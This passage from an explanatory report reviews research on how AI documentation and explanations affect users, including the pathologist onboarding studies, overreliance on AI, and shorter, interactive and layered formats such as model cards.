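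For *Hello AI* (2019), Carrie Cai, Samantha Winter, Lauren Wilcox and others interviewed 21 pathologists before, during and after showing them an AI's predictions about prostate cancer. The pathologists wanted to know why the AI had reached a particular result, but they also wanted to learn at the start about its strengths and limitations, its medical point of view (for example, whether it tends to grade cancers severely) and what its developers had designed it to do best. They compared this to what they know about colleagues they ask for a second opinion.

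The team then wrote an introduction of this kind for a study in which 20 pathologists graded biopsies with and without the assistant. *Onboarding Materials as Cross-functional Boundary Objects for Developing AI Assistants* (Cai, Winter and colleagues, 2021) describes the slides that participants read at the start and the short summary they received in each of the eight weeks.

Ordinary performance figures had proved almost useless to pathologists, because they did not know how their own accuracy compared with the AI's on each type of case. The slides therefore advised pathologists who were unsure whether a cancer was grade group 1 or 2 to consider the AI's answer carefully if it graded the cancer 1, because pathologists tend to grade such cases too high. Participants called this advice the most useful part.

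Of the 17 who gave feedback, nine mentioned the rule and eight did not, despite the weekly reminders:

| | Mentioned the rule | Did not |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without the AI | 71% | 69% |
| Accuracy with the AI | 78% | 72% |

The two groups were about equally good without the AI, which suggests that the rule helped people use it. But the researchers made this comparison only after seeing how many people remembered the rule, and more attentive pathologists might have both remembered it and used the AI better. Everyone received the slides, so we can't tell from this study how people would have done without them.

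### Confidence without understanding

The main evidence that explanations can backfire concerns local explanations. Cabrera and colleagues cite several experiments in which explanations made people more likely to follow an AI whether it was right or wrong. In some cases, the person and the AI together did worse than either would have done alone. *Engaging with AI* (2025) found that people considered detailed reasoning helpful, but it had little effect on when they followed the AI.

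People may also think they understand a system when they don't. *The Instrumental Dissolution of Typing* (2026) summarises a 2020 study by Kaur and colleagues in which detailed explanations often had this effect. Users with this false confidence also tended to check the system's output less well.

Studies of documentation also provide some direct evidence. *Improving governance outcomes through AI documentation* (Winecoff and Bogen, 2024) reviewed 37 proposed formats and 22 empirical studies. In one of those studies, people without technical training used documentation to assess a model's risks. A significant proportion got the model's basic purpose wrong, so they could hardly have judged its risks correctly.

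Asking readers whether they understand a system is a poor test of whether its description helped them. In the income experiment, some groups used the AI better than others, but the groups did not differ significantly in how well they thought they understood it. The bank would learn more by giving its clerks ten invented applications and asking which ones the system should not assess.

### Documents that nobody reads

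Many readers skim a document or give up on it. A participant in one study that Winecoff and Bogen review said, "I would lose patience after 30-40 seconds" if it took a lot of effort to find something. Many AI practitioners only skim the documentation before arranging a meeting, and user-experience designers often prefer to talk to the data scientists, like the professionals in the 2023 interviews who wanted to question developers directly.

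A short document can work well inside a company, where it helps people prepare better questions. It works much less well when a company builds on a model from another supplier, because the company often has nobody to ask about what the document leaves out or explains badly.

### Shorter, interactive and layered formats

Designers have suggested several ways to make descriptions more useful, with uneven evidence:

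| Proposal | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Shorter documents | Better and faster emails with the Impact Assessment Card |
| Interactive documents | Several studies found better understanding, particularly among non-technical readers |
| Notes on where the AI fails | Helped with some kinds of case, but not with others |
| A rule for when to consult the AI | Better results among pathologists who remembered it, without a control group |
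| A short card linked to a full report | The card has been tested against the report, but not the combination |
| Separate documents for different readers | Plausible, but the experiments above did not test it |

Bogucka and colleagues describe an earlier study in which non-experts found a short model card easier to understand than a long one but considered the AI it described slightly less trustworthy. That is a drawback only if the AI deserves more trust than they gave it. Interactive documents let readers open the details they need or try the model themselves, but Winecoff and Bogen warn that these documents take developers extra time to build and maintain, and can overwhelm people if badly organised.

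Stories of failure are a promising way to make risks concrete. Some RiskRAG users said that past incidents had made them more cautious, but the experiment could not isolate this effect because all participants read about an incident. AI Failure Cards uses comic strips about real failures to help non-technical readers suggest remedies.

Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026), in *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience*, argue for different reports for different readers, because investors, governments, civil society groups and researchers make different decisions. They offer this as advice and do not test it, and both have ties to Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that has published its own recommendations on disclosure. According to Winecoff and Bogen, though, separate documents take more work to maintain and can leave readers unsure which version is authoritative.

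Some of the problem may lie outside the document. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) reports an experiment with 180 people in which a change in incentives significantly reduced their overreliance on AI. If a bank pays its clerks by the number of applications they finish, even an excellent list of limitations may not persuade them to slow down.

### Does writing a description change the system?

A description could be worth writing even if few people read it, provided that the work makes developers notice and fix problems. The prostate cancer team is the best example. Cai and colleagues found that the pathologists' questions revealed several things the team did not know or had not written down:

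- The team did not know on which cases pathologists were weaker than the model, so it extended its comparison of the two.
- Different engineers knew about different strange errors, such as calling half of a single gland cancerous, and nobody had a complete list. The team collected them.
- Pathologists feared a missed tumour much more than a false alarm, which they could catch themselves. The team adjusted the model to miss fewer tumours.

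The wording of the questions mattered as well. When the team asked an engineer on another project to describe a model's inputs, the engineer answered "images and metadata". When the team then asked what a doctor would normally consider that the model does not receive, the engineer mentioned how the disease had developed over time, which is far more useful to a doctor.

However, a question in a document may not be enough to make a team act. Pathologists also wanted to know how the model handled particular kinds of difficult tissue. The team lacked the labels to answer this and at first decided not to pay for them. It added them later, mainly because the model's accuracy had stopped improving. This is also the team's own account of a single project, and it includes no comparison with a similar team that skipped the slides.

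Winecoff and Bogen found mixed evidence elsewhere. In one study, practitioners who had documentation for a dataset were more likely to raise ethical concerns without being prompted. Those without it often recognised similar concerns when the researcher asked. Both groups struggled to say what they would do about these concerns.

Writers of documentation also often misunderstand how bias arises, so they may say it is irrelevant to their work. They make more errors and note fewer ethical problems when they have to leave their usual software to fill in a form. Automation would save them time, but it could also remove the reflection that was meant to benefit them. Even developers who notice a problem may lack the authority to fix it. At one organisation, staff recognised that race is complex, but the organisation still recorded it in fixed, mutually exclusive categories.

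Winecoff and Bogen find limited evidence directly linking documentation to better governance. They consider it plausible that documentation informs users, helps teams work together, prompts ethical reflection and improves development in general, but a lack of time, incentives or authority can block each of these benefits. For 26 of the 37 formats they list, including model cards, datasheets and FactSheets, the only evaluation was filling in the form for a real or invented case.

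### How far the results reach

Most of the experiments were short. Participants spent five to ten minutes on each email about the supermarket systems, and about 15 minutes on the whole income task. They knew a bad decision would harm nobody. People at work have more reason to be careful, but they have less time and may stop noticing a warning they have seen 500 times. The pathologists' eight weeks come closer to real use, although they too were in a study.

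The documents were also much simpler than a 200-page system card. None of these experiments tested a description that covers every item on the Global Explanation Checklist, or measured what a reader gains from each item. Most of their evidence concerns performance, risks and limitations, and very little of it concerns whether people benefit from learning a system's structure or process.

It is especially uncertain how far the results apply to general-purpose AI, because most of the systems in these experiments had a single task, such as naming birds. *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025) says it is still unclear how people trust and rely on AI agents built on general-purpose models. Winecoff and Bogen write that a general-purpose model's properties may not be relevant to a particular product built on it, and they call for research on how to document these models.

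A company with one specific use can still run a small test. The online shop could give half of its supervisors a page on the complaints its agent handles badly, then count the wrong refunds each group approved and the valid ones it refused. If the page only made supervisors refuse more refunds, valid or not, the shop would know to rewrite it.
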